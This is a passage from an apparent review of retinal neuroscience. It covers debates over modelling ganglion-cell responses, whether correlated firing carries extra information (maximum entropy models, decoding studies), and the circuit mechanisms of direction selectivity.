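The network probably did not just memorise its training data, even though it had about 150,000 parameters and the simpler models had about 4,000. McIntosh and colleagues measured accuracy on parts of the recordings that they had kept out of training, and a network trained on 25 minutes of data did better than an LN model trained on all 60 minutes. Networks trained only on white noise also predicted responses to natural scenes better than the simpler models did, although networks trained on natural scenes learned a more varied set of features.

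Adding layers improved the predictions up to three layers and not beyond, so the team inferred that two-layer models would do worse. This bears directly on the standard model, because Meister's basic equation has two layers. The bipolar cells filter and rectify, and the ganglion cell adds up the results and applies a threshold. Virgili and Marre likewise write that two-layer models have done well with still photographs that flash on, but that natural movies seem to need at least three layers. They also cite later work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023) for this conclusion.

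This objection does not apply to Meister's fuller equation, because the amacrine cells add a third layer between the bipolar and ganglion cells. The evidence therefore counts against only the basic form of the standard model. The full form could predict responses to natural movies, but Meister remarks that researchers rarely model the retina in such generality.

Deep networks have not solved the problem either. In *The openretina Project* (2026), D'Agostino, Zenkel and colleagues, including Marre, described a software package for training and comparing such models on shared data. They tested networks on recordings from mice, salamanders and marmosets and found that the models failed to capture a substantial part of the explainable variance.

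Explainable variance is the part of the variance in a cell's response that comes from the stimulus rather than from noise. Suppose a cell's response has a variance of 10, and repeats of the same movie show that 4 of this is noise. A perfect model could account for the other 6. If a model's average squared error is 7, then 4 of that is unavoidable noise and 3 is the model's own error, so the model has captured half of the explainable variance. Across the movie data sets, the networks captured between 45% and 71%.

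This result can't be compared directly with the much higher, near-ceiling result from the salamander, because the two measures differ. A correlation ignores errors of scale, so a model that always predicted exactly half the true firing rate would get a perfect score. The newer measure penalises that error. It also depends on a good estimate of the noise, and one of the mouse data sets had only three repeats for estimating it. The recordings differed in so many ways, including species, method and stimulus, that the team could not say why some scores were higher than others. A reviewer of the paper added that errors in spike sorting could lower the scores. Some of the missing variance may therefore come from flaws in the data.

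The two camps confront each other directly in the published reviews. To show what the package can do, the team used a trained network to search for the image that would most excite a mouse cell called W3. The search found either a bright pattern or a dark one, depending on where it started. By mapping which small changes to an image would raise the predicted response, the team showed that the cell responds to contrast of either sign.

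One reviewer objected that this was obvious in advance. An existing circuit model of the W3 cell, with rectified ON and OFF subunits, already implies it. The simplest such cell responds to a brightness change b with max(0, b) + max(0, −b), which is the size of b, so a search for the best stimulus will brighten or darken it depending on where the search starts. The reviewer argued that black-box models are useful in brain areas where the circuit is poorly known, but asked what they add in the retina, where so much is known.

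The objection is strong on explanation, since one line is enough to describe in the circuit model what took a search and a map to find in the network. It does not settle the question of prediction, because the reviewer wrote that the circuit model can predict the response to any stimulus but gave no score for its accuracy on natural movies. The benchmark has no such score either, since it includes only deep networks and LN models. In reply, the developers promised to explain better what predictive models contribute and to show how the package could help compare them with circuit models.

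### Can a model that fits anything explain anything?

Meister points out that his model is a universal approximator, meaning that with the right filters it can in principle compute any function of space and time. He counts this as a strength. An obvious objection is that a model able to fit every possible cell explains little by fitting the actual ones.

It is easy to see where the flexibility comes from. Suppose that a cell responds only to medium brightness. Three rectified subunits with different thresholds are enough to imitate it:

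G = max(0, b) − 2 max(0, b − 1) + max(0, b − 2)

This is 0 at b = 0, rises to 1 at b = 1, then returns to 0 at b = 2 and stays there. A row of such peaks with different heights can match any curve as closely as one likes, and mathematicians proved similar results for functions of many variables in 1989. So if ganglion cells had fired behind a moving object instead of near its leading edge, some choice of parameters would have fitted that too. The same objection applies to any item on Meister's list when a fit is the only evidence for it.

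The reply is that the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of subunits of any kind, whereas the retina has a fixed set of parts. Mammals have about a dozen types of bipolar cell. In the equations, each bipolar type has one filter, Kᵢ, whichever ganglion cell it feeds, so a filter chosen to explain one type of ganglion cell must also work for all the others that receive the same input. With few exceptions, bipolar cells excite and amacrine cells inhibit. The weights follow the same pattern across a patch of retina, and the wiring diagrams show which cell types can connect.

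These constraints matter most when researchers measure the circuit's parts before fitting the model. The subunits were originally a guess to explain the cat's Y cells, and physiologists later identified them as bipolar cells. In 2012 Gregory Schwartz and colleagues built a model around the reconstructed connections between bipolar cells and one type of ganglion cell. According to Virgili and Marre, it could predict how the ganglion cell would respond to textures at various orientations. A universal approximator with free parameters could not have predicted those responses in advance.

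But this protection weakens as modellers add components. Some amacrine cells carry different signals in different branches, and some bipolar cells receive separate inhibition at each output terminal. Meister suggests treating each such branch or terminal as another subunit. He also allows for synapses whose output declines with use and for adjustable sensitivity before the bipolar cell. All of these have good biological evidence, but each adds parameters, and once terminals are modelled separately, a bipolar type no longer supplies the same signal to every ganglion cell. A successful fit then explains more if more of the added parameters come from independent measurements.

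Maxwell Turner and Fred Rieke tested the model's assumptions without fitting a large model. They showed a natural image to the centre of a primate parasol cell's receptive field, then a simplified stimulus that should produce the same response if the cell adds up light linearly. For OFF parasol cells the two responses differed, as expected if the cell's subunits are rectified. For ON parasol cells they matched, although the same cells had responded nonlinearly to artificial patterns. Later work from Rieke's laboratory traced part of this asymmetry to the light receptors, which respond nonlinearly to the large swings in brightness in natural images.

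That finding exposes a weak point in the first equation, which treats everything up to the bipolar cell as linear. Meister acknowledges the problem, writing that the linear step is a fair approximation because many experiments vary the light only over a limited range, but that models of natural vision may need an added control on sensitivity. Virgili and Marre are worried about this kind of approximation, which holds for most laboratory stimuli but breaks down in natural scenes.

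### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their opposing verdicts suggest. Both accept that a single filter fails for many cells, that rectified bipolar subunits are real and important, and that the retina changes its responses as conditions change. Neither claims to know what most cell types are for. In *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022), Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch call the role of the individual types, and of their diversity, one of the most fundamental riddles in research on early vision. Meister lists the same puzzle among his open questions.

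They disagree about whether a model built from known retinal parts can accurately predict responses to natural movies. Meister's evidence is a list of phenomena. Experimenters produced most of them with stimuli designed for the purpose and explained them with parameters chosen for each case. The opposing evidence is mainly accuracy scores for models not built from retinal parts. Neither directly tests whether a model built from those parts would succeed. A better test would set the bipolar filters from measurements, use the same filters for every ganglion cell type in a patch, and compare the predictions with those of a deep network on the same movies.

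More data of that kind would not resolve the disagreement about what counts as understanding. Meister values a model simple enough to reason about without calculation, and is willing to leave out a good deal of biological detail to get it. Virgili and Marre put more weight on natural scenes, but they do not treat accurate prediction as sufficient either. They argue that a network that predicts a cell perfectly may be as hard to understand as the cell, and that some cells may have no compact description. For those cells, they would ask how useful the response is for a particular visual task.

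But Meister also has to care about accuracy on natural scenes, because his stated aim is to predict firing from light, and natural scenes are the light the retina normally receives.

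## Whether cells that fire together carry extra information

A model could predict every ganglion cell's average response perfectly and still miss how the cells fire together. Neighbouring ganglion cells fire at the same moment far more often than chance would predict. If these joint spikes carry extra information, the brain has to look at combinations of cells to get it. Otherwise, both the brain and the physiologist can treat each fibre in the optic nerve as a separate channel. Physiologists have argued about this question of readout since the 1990s. They had plenty of data, but for much of that time they were measuring different things.

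### Two reasons for firing together

Suppose an experimenter divides a recording into 20-millisecond bins, and each of two neighbouring cells fires in 2% of them. If the cells fired independently, both would fire in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the bins, or 0.04%. In the recording, both fire in 0.2%, five times the chance rate. The correlation is still weak by the usual measure, since the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is (0.002 − 0.0004) / (0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.08.

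Two different situations could produce these numbers. In one, a dark spot covers both receptive fields in 20% of the bins. In those bins, each cell fires with a probability of 10%, independently of the other. In the rest, both are silent. Each cell then fires in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all bins, and both fire in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%. The cells fire together only because the same spot drives them both, which physiologists call signal correlation.

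In the other situation, the screen stays blank and both cells receive input from an interneuron whose voltage fluctuates at random. The voltage is high in 20% of the bins, and in those bins each cell fires with a probability of 10%. The arithmetic is the same, but this correlation is called noise correlation because the cells share variation that occurs while the stimulus does not change.

Repeating the stimulus separates coincidences caused by the spot from those caused by the interneuron. The experimenter shows the same movie many times and compares cell A's spikes from one showing with cell B's spikes from another. The spot returns at the same moment in every showing, so the coincidences it causes stay at 0.2%. The interneuron's fluctuations do not repeat, so the coincidences they cause fall to the chance level of 0.04%. In *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, Ding,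 Lee and colleagues (2024) define the total correlation as the sum of signal and noise correlation.

### Information in the spikes and information lost by a reader

Noise correlation raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the spikes carry more or less information about the image than they would if each cell's noise were independent. The second is how much information a later neuron or a computer program loses by interpreting the spikes as if the noise were independent.

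The blank-screen cells show how a reader that assumes independence can go wrong. Suppose a dark spot raises each cell's chance of firing from 2% to 10%, and the cells fire independently while the spot is there, so both fire in 1% of those bins. Each cell is then five times as likely to fire with a spot as without one, and the reader treats a joint spike as 5 × 5 = 25 times as likely with a spot. But both cells fire in 0.2% of bins without a spot, so a joint spike is only five times as likely with one. The second spike adds no evidence, and the reader overestimates the odds of a spot fivefold.

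The error disappears if the cells keep firing together at five times chance when the spot appears. Both cells then fire in 5% of those bins, so the true ratio for a joint spike is 5% to 0.2%, or 25, as the reader assumed. The strength of a correlation therefore does not show how much error results from ignoring it.

Redundancy is the overlap between what two cells convey. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) express it as a fraction of the information in the less informative cell. The fraction is 0 if the cells convey independent information and 1 if one cell conveys nothing that the other does not. Signal correlation alone can make two cells redundant, so high redundancy is not evidence that decoding the cells' responses requires taking noise correlation into account.

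### The first studies of pairs

In 1995 Markus Meister, Leon Lagnado and Denis Baylor recorded many salamander ganglion cells at once and found that neighbours often fired within 10 milliseconds of each other. These joint spikes occurred up to 20 times as often as the shared stimulus could explain and made up most of the spikes in the recordings. They also found that the region of the image that drove the joint spikes differed from the receptive fields of the individual cells. They suggested that joint spikes might be symbols in a code that uses several neurons at once.

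In 2001, Sheila Nirenberg, Peter Latham and colleagues reached what looked like the opposite conclusion, that ganglion cells act largely as independent encoders. They showed natural movies to mouse retinas and calculated that a decoder could ignore the correlated firing in a pair of cells and still recover more than 90% of the information the pair carried about the movie.

Both results can be right, because Meister's group measured how often cells fire together and why, while Nirenberg's group measured how much information is lost when the correlation is ignored. *Role of correlations in population coding* (2011) explains why joint spikes can be frequent yet unnecessary. If they become more common only when firing rates rise, the brain can use the rates, which are usually easier to estimate. The brain could also use the joint spikes and ignore the rates, though the chapter warns that this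 would be very difficult to demonstrate experimentally.

The 2001 study looked at only two cells at a time. An effect that is negligible in each pair could still be large in the whole population, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of cells. A group of 10 cells contains 45 pairs, and a group of 200 contains 19,900.

### Ten cells and the Ising model

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) showed how large the combined effect could be. They recorded 40 salamander ganglion cells during natural movies and noted which cells fired in each 20-millisecond bin. Ninety per cent of the correlation coefficients between pairs lay between −0.02 and 0.1, so the two cells in the example above would have been typical. Yet ten of the 40 cells fired together several times a minute, which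 would have happened about once every three weeks if the cells had been independent.

To see whether pairs could explain such events, the team chose groups of ten cells. Ten cells that either fire or stay silent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Many different sets of probabilities for these patterns would agree with the measured firing rates and pairwise correlations. The team picked the set with the highest entropy, which is a measure of unpredictability, because it adds no structure beyond what the measurements require. The result is the pairwise maximum entropy model:

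P(σ₁, …, σ_N) = (1/Z) exp[ Σᵢ hᵢσᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ ]

Here σᵢ is +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it is silent. The bias hᵢ sets how readily the cell fires on its own. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ makes it more likely that cells i and j do the same thing, and a negative coupling makes it less likely. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets made of many small interacting parts. For ten cells it has 10 biases and 45 couplings, so it must fit the probabilities of 1,024 patterns with 55 numbers.

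The correlations in a group of cells make its firing patterns more predictable than they would be if the cells were independent, and the pairwise model captured about 90% of that difference. The result also held in guinea pigs and with other movies. Interactions between pairs seemed to be enough to explain the patterns, without special interactions among three or more cells.

The formula describes how often the retina produces each pattern, but it does little to explain what information the patterns carry to the brain. It has no term for the image, and its couplings combine signal and noise correlation.

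### From ten cells to two hundred

Schneidman and colleagues then extrapolated to larger groups of cells. The entropy of N independent cells would grow in proportion to N, but the reduction due to correlation grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, and so to N². At about 200 cells the reduction would equal the independent entropy, and the firing of any one cell would be perfectly predictable from the rest. They did not expect a real retina to reach this limit, but they thought that a patch of 200 cells must be very strongly ordered. The brain might then be able to correct errors by reconstructing the activity of the whole patch from a few of its cells.

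The extrapolation fails by about 100 cells, well before 200. Suppose that each cell contributes one unit of entropy and each pair removes 0.01 units. Ten cells form 45 pairs and have 10 − 0.45 = 9.55 units. A hundred cells form 4,950 pairs and have 100 − 49.5 = 50.5 units, while 150 cells form 11,175 pairs and have about 38 units. But the entropy of 150 cells can't be lower than that of the first hundred, because adding cells to a group never reduces its total entropy.

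Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), two of whom had worked on the 2001 study, made this argument in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*. They also questioned how much the good fit at ten cells meant. At one spike a second, ten cells produce on average only 0.2 spikes in a 20-millisecond bin. Most bins contain no spikes or one, and few contain more than two, so a model built to match single cells and pairs is almost certain to fit well. Roudi and colleagues proved that when the expected number of spikes per bin is well below one, the model's relative error is small and grows in proportion to the number of cells, whatever the true interactions are. A good fit in this range is therefore not evidence that the model would fit large groups. Shorter bins make the fit look better still, but they also make it less reasonable to treat each bin as independent of the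 one before. Most of the neural populations that researchers had studied by then were too small to avoid this problem.

Jonathon Shlens, E. J. Chichilnisky and colleagues tested larger populations in macaques. In 2006 they found that pairwise interactions between immediate neighbours accounted well for the joint firing of parasol cells. In 2009 they examined complete populations of about 50 to 100 ON parasol cells, and neighbour interactions still reproduced 99% of the structure of joint firing. But the activity of a cell's neighbours predicted no more than 20% of the variability in its firing, so the population did not show the strong order that had been predicted, at least in these cells.

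The macaque and salamander results are hard to compare directly. The macaque populations contained a single cell type, whose receptive fields overlap only a little, whereas the salamander recordings mixed types with heavily overlapping fields. The salamander experiments also used natural movies, which add signal correlation over long distances. The macaque result shows that a large population of ganglion cells need not be strongly ordered, but it does not settle the question for the salamander.

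### The claim that the retina sits at a critical point

Gašper Tkačik, Thierry Mora, William Bialek and colleagues studied the salamander retina using recordings of more than a hundred cells. They added terms to the pairwise model so that it also matched how often any given number of cells fired together. Based on the fitted model, they made the bolder claim that the retina is at a critical point. A magnet reaches its critical point at the temperature where it loses its magnetism, and a small disturbance in one part can then affect distant parts. If the retina had adjusted itself to such a point, this might be a principle of neural coding.

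Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2017) explain the test, and dispute what it shows, in *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations*. The analyst takes the fitted probability P(x) of each firing pattern x and introduces an artificial temperature T by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the probabilities are those of the real data. A higher temperature makes them more equal, and a lower one favours the patterns that were already common. The analyst then calculates the specific heat for n cells:

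c(T) = Var[log P_T(x)] / n

The specific heat measures how widely firing patterns differ in probability. Tkačik and colleagues found that, as they included more cells, its peak grew and moved towards T = 1, the temperature at which the model describes the real network. In a physical system, both would be signs of a critical point.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues applied the same analysis to 316 simulated cells. Each had an ordinary centre–surround filter followed by a threshold, and neighbours shared some random noise. Both signs appeared even though nobody had tuned the simulation to a critical point.

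The specific heat is the variance of log P divided by n, the number of cells. If the cells are independent, log P is a sum of n independent terms, so its variance grows in proportion to n and the specific heat stays constant. If a shared influence makes all the cells more active at some times than at others, log P rises and falls by an amount proportional to n, so its variance grows with n² and the specific heat grows with n. The team proved that in a simplified model with identical cells, almost any correlation produces both signs when the analyst draws groups of increasing size at random from one large recording, as Tkačik's group had done. For weak correlations, the rate of growth is proportional to the strength of the correlation.

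The measured specific heat shows only that the cells are correlated, which researchers already knew. The retina might still be near a critical point in some sense, but this test cannot distinguish such a retina from one that is not. Recording more cells would not help, because the signs of criticality would get stronger in either case.

### How much a better reader gains

None of this work on patterns measured how well the image could be recovered from the spikes. Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*. They recorded 27 macaque parasol cells, 11 ON and 16 OFF, during white noise. Their version of the generalised linear model also included the recent spikes of a cell's neighbours. In one ON cell, a spike in a neighbouring ON cell briefly tripled the predicted firing rate. They then refitted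 the model without the neighbours' spikes.

The two versions predicted each cell's average response equally well, but only the version that included neighbouring cells reproduced the joint spikes. Averaging over repeats removes noise correlation, so the accuracy scores physiologists use to compare single-cell models would not have shown this difference.

The team used each version to reconstruct 150-millisecond stretches of the flicker from the spikes of the whole population. The version with neighbours recovered 20% more information. When the team decoded isolated pairs from the same recording, the gain was at most 10%, in line with the earlier work on pairs. The findings of "largely independent" and "20% more" thus differed partly because they were based on different numbers of cells.

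In *Determining the role of correlated firing in large populations of neurons*, Meytlis, Nichols and Nirenberg (2012) repeated the analysis on several mouse retinas. They found a gain of about 13% with white noise, not far from Pillow's 20%, and no statistically significant gain with natural scenes. They took these results to support the view that correlations matter little, whereas Pillow's group had called knowledge of the correlations critical for extracting all the information. Much of this disagreement is over whether a gain of 13 or 20% is large, which more data can't settle.

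### Daylight and moonlight

All these decoding studies used daylight levels, but the retina also works in light so dim that only the rods respond. In *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020) compared the two conditions by recording rat retinas first at about the level of moonlight and then in light 10,000 times brighter. They followed the same cells from one level to the other by the voltage pattern that each cell left on the array.

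They concentrated on the OFF brisk-transient cell, which probably corresponds to the OFF parasol cell of primates. Each group had a central cell and at least four neighbours. As in Pillow's study, the team fitted one model with coupling between the cells and one without, and used each to reconstruct the flicker of a single square.

The decoder with coupling recovered 22% more information in daylight, averaged over 55 groups, and 105% more in dim light, averaged over 37 groups. The noise correlation between neighbours, as the team measured it, was more than twice as high in dim light as in daylight. Inhibitory surrounds weaken in dim light, so the centres of neighbouring receptive fields overlap more, and electrical synapses between certain amacrine cells probably spread the same noise to many ganglion cells.

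The decoder that ignored correlations often did worse than one that used only the central cell. This happened in about half the groups in daylight and in 83% of them in dim light. In those dim-light groups, the central cell alone yielded 75% more information on average than the whole group decoded without correlations.

An example with two cells shows how more data can make a reader of their responses worse. Suppose a spot changes cell A's response by 1 and changes the response of cell B, which is further from the spot, by ½. The noise in each cell has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two cells' noise is 0.8. A reader's score is the square of the change it detects, divided by the variance of its noise.

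- Using A alone gives a score of 1² / 1 = 1.
- A reader that assumes independent noise weights each cell by its signal and computes A + ½B. The spot changes this sum by 1.25, but the shared noise adds up too, and the variance is 1 + ¼ + 0.8 = 2.05. The score is 1.25² / 2.05 ≈ 0.76.
- A reader that knows about the correlation computes A − ½B. The spot changes this by only 0.75, but most of the shared noise cancels and the variance is 1 + ¼ − 0.8 = 0.45. The score is 0.75² / 0.45 = 1.25.

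If the noise had been independent, A + ½B would also have scored 1.25, because the variance would have been 1.25. So in this example, the correlation does not change how much information the spikes carry. Yet a study that compared the two readers would report a gain of 64% from taking the correlation into account. The gains of 20% in macaques and 105% in rats likewise measure how much better one reader does than another on the same spikes. They do not show that a retina without noise correlation would send less information to the brain.

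The gain from including correlations also depended strongly on cell type. For OFF brisk-sustained cells in the same retinas, it was only 3% in daylight and 4% in dim light. Ruda and colleagues use this to question Meytlis and colleagues' finding that correlations don't matter in natural scenes, since that study had not identified the types of its cells. In the rat, noise correlations during a movie filmed from a cat's head were similar to or stronger than those during white noise. But Ruda and colleagues did not decode that movie. For natural images they used a simplified simulation, which gave much the same result as white noise.

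The synchronous spikes of the rat cells did not provide a sharper image than the cells' individual spikes. This counts against one version of the idea Meister's group proposed in 1995, although that group studied a different species and different cell types.

### Natural scenes

In *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information transmitted by the primate retina*, Wu, Brackbill and colleagues (2024) recorded several hundred macaque ganglion cells of the four most common types and reconstructed natural images from their spikes. Some images flashed for a tenth of a second, while others jittered for half a second, as an image does when the eye drifts slightly while looking at something. The reconstructions scored about 0.64 to 0.69 on a measure of visual similarity. When the team removed the coupling between cells from their model, the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in every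 retina.

This resembles Pillow's result but had a different cause. The team also shuffled the repeats, combining each cell's response from one showing with other cells' responses from other showings, which removes noise correlation but keeps signal correlation. Shuffling lowered the score by less than 0.01 in every case, so the coupling had mostly helped by capturing signal correlations that the rest of the model missed. The model's single linear filter probably got the response to natural images partly wrong, and the neighbours' spikes made up for some of the error.

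A coupled model can therefore outperform an uncoupled one just because the uncoupled one describes single cells badly. This objection applies less to Pillow's result, because the sharp peaks of joint firing disappeared when the team shuffled the repeats, and improving the model's filters did not change the gain from coupling.

The shuffling test also has a weakness. The decoder was still designed for correlations that shuffling had removed, which might have hidden a benefit of removing them. But noise correlations were weak in these recordings, except among OFF parasol cells. Signal correlations in natural vision are large, and *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) reports that gaze shifts increase them in marmosets and mice.

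Ding and colleagues asked instead whether noise correlations change the amount of information in the spikes. They used a network model of the salamander retina and added independent noise to each unit, so noise correlations between the model's ganglion cells arose only from shared inputs. These correlations matched the recorded ones. The team then calculated how well the population's responses distinguished small changes to a natural image. Shuffling the repeats, which removes noise correlations, made the responses easier to distinguish at every population size, so the correlations reduce the information in this model. This is compatible with the gains in macaques and rats, because a decoder can benefit from taking correlations into account even when they reduce the information available.

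It is harder to reconcile with *Stimulus-invariant aspects of the retinal code drive discriminability of natural scenes*, in which Hoshal, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found that noise correlation helps. They showed a salamander retina five natural movies, each at least 80 times, and recorded 93 cells. They fitted a pairwise model to groups of 20 cells, but let each cell's bias hᵢ change over time during the movie. The biases then account for the signal correlation, and the couplings Jᵢⱼ account for the noise correlation.

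The couplings were similar for all five movies, although the team had fitted each movie separately. The strongest 10% described the firing patterns almost as well as the full set. Schneidman's group had instead described a dense network of weak couplings. Much of the difference comes from the method, since the earlier couplings also had to account for the stimulus. Some strongly coupled cells appeared to share input from the same bipolar cell. For others, the timing suggested electrical synapses with a common amacrine cell.

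Hoshal and colleagues then generated artificial spikes from the fitted models and asked how long an ideal reader would need to identify the movie. It took a few seconds with couplings and nearly twice as long without them. In the case without couplings, both the spikes and the reader's model lacked them, so this comparison, unlike Pillow's, concerns information in the spikes.

Ding's and Hoshal's groups reached opposite answers for the same kind of animal, but they tested different tasks. Detecting a small change in an image requires precise responses, and noise shared between cells makes them less precise. Identifying which of five movies was shown depends on how often each firing pattern occurs overall, and couplings between cells can make those frequencies more distinctive. Both groups also relied on responses generated by models. A direct test would use the same recorded spikes for both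 tasks.

### What the brain does with joint spikes

Whether noise correlation helps or harms therefore depends on the task, and how much is lost by ignoring it depends on how the spikes are decoded. In a living animal, the brain determines both the task and the decoding. Pillow and colleagues, Ruda and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all caution that their decoders measure the information available in the spikes and are not models of what the brain does.

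A real neuron might do much worse than an ideal decoder. In the example with cells A and B, the best decoder subtracts one cell's activity from the other's. Ganglion cells mostly excite their targets, so a neuron in the brain would need an inhibitory neuron in between to subtract. A neuron that only added its inputs would resemble the decoder that scored 0.76.

The rat experiment suggests that if neurons in the brain use the spikes of OFF brisk-transient cells efficiently, they should combine them differently in moonlight and in daylight. Neurons that receive input from brisk-sustained cells could combine those cells' spikes the same way at both light levels. Some neurons in the thalamus receive most of their input from a single type of ganglion cell, so the prediction is testable in principle. Ruda and colleagues note that few studies of the visual cortex have covered both light levels,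 and that those few found fairly stable receptive fields.

An experimenter could also record several ganglion cells together with a neuron they drive, and check whether joint spikes affect that neuron more than the same spikes arriving separately. Even if they do, the animal might not use the difference. To find out, the experimenter would have to disrupt the timing of joint spikes without changing any cell's firing rate, and see whether the animal's vision got worse.

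## How some cells detect the direction of motion

In 1963 Horace Barlow and Richard Hill described ganglion cells in the rabbit's retina that fire vigorously when an object crosses the receptive field in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way (the null direction). The preferred direction differs from cell to cell. Most of this research concerns ON–OFF cells, whose preferred direction is the same for light and dark objects. Researchers agree that the cells respond this way but have argued about the mechanism for sixty years, and Meister calls it "the most intensely debated example of retinal computation".

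### Barlow and Levick's veto

A map of where a stationary spot excites the cell does not predict its preferred direction. Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, therefore looked for an interaction between neighbouring points. They moved a black-and-white edge behind a slit and narrowed the slit until the cell responded equally to both directions. The receptive fields were several degrees wide, but the ten cells they tested could still distinguish the directions through slits 0.1 to 0.4 degrees wide. The cells could do this almost anywhere in the field, so the mechanism had to be small and repeated perhaps a dozen times or more within one receptive field.

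Barlow and Levick then lit two narrow slits, each alone and one after the other. When the slits were about a quarter of a degree apart, lighting one alone produced 5.1 spikes on average and lighting the other alone produced 3.2, a total of 8.3. Lighting them in the null order produced only 1.6 spikes, so the first slit must have inhibited the response to the second. Lighting them in the preferred order produced 13.9, more than the sum of the separate responses. They noticed this boost but thought it less important than the inhibition.

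They proposed that each point in the image excites the ganglion cell and also sends inhibition sideways, which blocks the response from the next point in the null direction. Suppose that the excitatory and inhibitory inputs are 50 micrometres apart and that inhibition acts 50 milliseconds later than excitation. An edge moving at 1 millimetre a second also takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one input to the other.

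- In the null direction, the edge reaches the inhibitory input at 0 milliseconds and the excitatory input at 50. The delayed inhibition also acts at 50 milliseconds, so it coincides with the excitation and cancels it.
- In the preferred direction, the edge reaches the excitatory input at 0 milliseconds and the inhibitory input at 50. The inhibition acts at 100 milliseconds, too late to stop the spikes.

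More generally, for a distance d, a speed v and a delay τ, inhibition trails excitation by τ + d/v in the preferred direction and by τ − d/v in the null direction. At a tenth of the speed, d/v is 500 milliseconds, so in the null direction inhibition arrives 450 milliseconds before excitation and may have worn off by the time excitation arrives. Barlow and Levick saw this in a cell that responded to null motion at 0.7 degrees a second but not at 5 degrees a second. They also pointed out that the scheme needs no delay if inhibition lasts longer than excitation.

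They considered an alternative in which delayed excitation from one point coincides with excitation from the next, so that the cell detects the preferred sequence instead of rejecting the null one. They favoured the veto because of the deficit of spikes in the null order, but wrongly guessed that horizontal cells delivered the inhibition. The ganglion cell's spikes could show that something inhibited it, but not which interneuron was responsible.

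### The starburst amacrine cell

Most of the inhibition comes from the starburst amacrine cell, whose branches radiate in all directions from the cell body. Swellings near the branch tips release the transmitters GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them.

Direction selectivity depends on these cells. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* recounts that when researchers selectively destroyed them in the retinas of mice and rabbits, the ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity and the animals lost the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving scene.

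In 2002 Thomas Euler, Peter Detwiler and Winfried Denk discovered that the branches of a starburst cell are already direction-selective. Calcium inside a branch rises more when an object moves outward, from the cell body towards the tip, than when it moves inward. The cell as a whole has no preferred direction because its branches point every way. A fluorescent sensor for GABA, tested in the retina, also gave a direction-selective signal, according to *iGABASnFR2 is an improved genetically encoded protein sensor of GABA* (2026).

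### What the wiring diagram settled

Recordings from pairs of cells had shown that a starburst cell inhibits a ganglion cell more strongly when the starburst cell lies on the null side, the side an object moving in the null direction comes from. The stronger inhibition could come from more synapses or from stronger ones. Studies with light microscopes had given contradictory answers.

Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, settled the matter by recording and mapping the same tissue. They recorded calcium signals from 634 cells in a mouse retina while showing it motion in eight directions, and identified 25 ON–OFF direction-selective ganglion cells. They then imaged the patch with an electron microscope, located the recorded cells, and traced six of these ganglion cells along with 24 starburst cells. The stain did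 not show synapses directly, so they counted places where a starburst swelling wrapped around a ganglion cell branch. They checked 43 such contacts in a conventionally stained retina, and all had the features of synapses.

Starburst cells on the null side made 524 of the 831 contacts found, those on the preferred side made 41, and those lying more to the sides made the remaining 266. The direction of the individual branch also mattered. When a starburst cell lay to one side, three-quarters of its synapses were on branches that pointed closer to the null direction than a straight line between the two cell bodies did.

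These findings fit the branches' preference for outward motion. A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion receives most of its inhibition from starburst cells on its right, through branches that point left. Leftward motion runs outward along those branches, so it triggers the most GABA release, which suppresses the ganglion cell's response.

The map did not contain every functional connection. Paired recordings show that acetylcholine reaches a ganglion cell from starburst cells on all sides, including the preferred side, where Briggman and colleagues found few synapses. They suggested that acetylcholine might diffuse through the tissue to receptors some distance away. The map also could not explain why a starburst branch responds more to outward motion.

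### Why starburst branches respond to outward motion

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why starburst cells respond more to outward motion. In *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells* (2007), Hausselt, Euler and colleagues recorded voltages from starburst cell bodies while showing expanding and contracting rings. The cells responded more to expanding rings even when drugs blocked inhibition. They concluded that inhibition from other cells was not essential and that voltage-gated channels, pores in the membrane that open when the voltage changes, probably amplified the response to outward motion. Others proposed that neighbouring starburst cells inhibit each other's responses to inward motion.

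Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, looked for the answer in the excitatory inputs. They traced 195 OFF bipolar cells and 79 OFF starburst cells in the same images as Briggman's team. Type 2 bipolar cells mostly touched starburst branches near the starburst cell body, and type 3a cells mostly further out. Earlier imaging had shown that type 2 responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than type 3a.

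This could work with the same numbers as the veto example if the slow input is near the cell body, the fast one is 50 micrometres further out, and the slow signal lags by 50 milliseconds. An edge moving outward at 1 millimetre a second reaches the slow input at 0 milliseconds and the fast one at 50, so both signals arrive at 50 milliseconds and add up. An edge moving inward reaches the fast input at 0 and the slow one at 50, so the signals arrive 100 milliseconds apart. Barlow and Levick had rejected this excitatory scheme for the ganglion cell, but here it is applied one stage earlier in the circuit. In the full model, the fast input also drops below its resting level after responding, which helps to cancel the response to inward motion.

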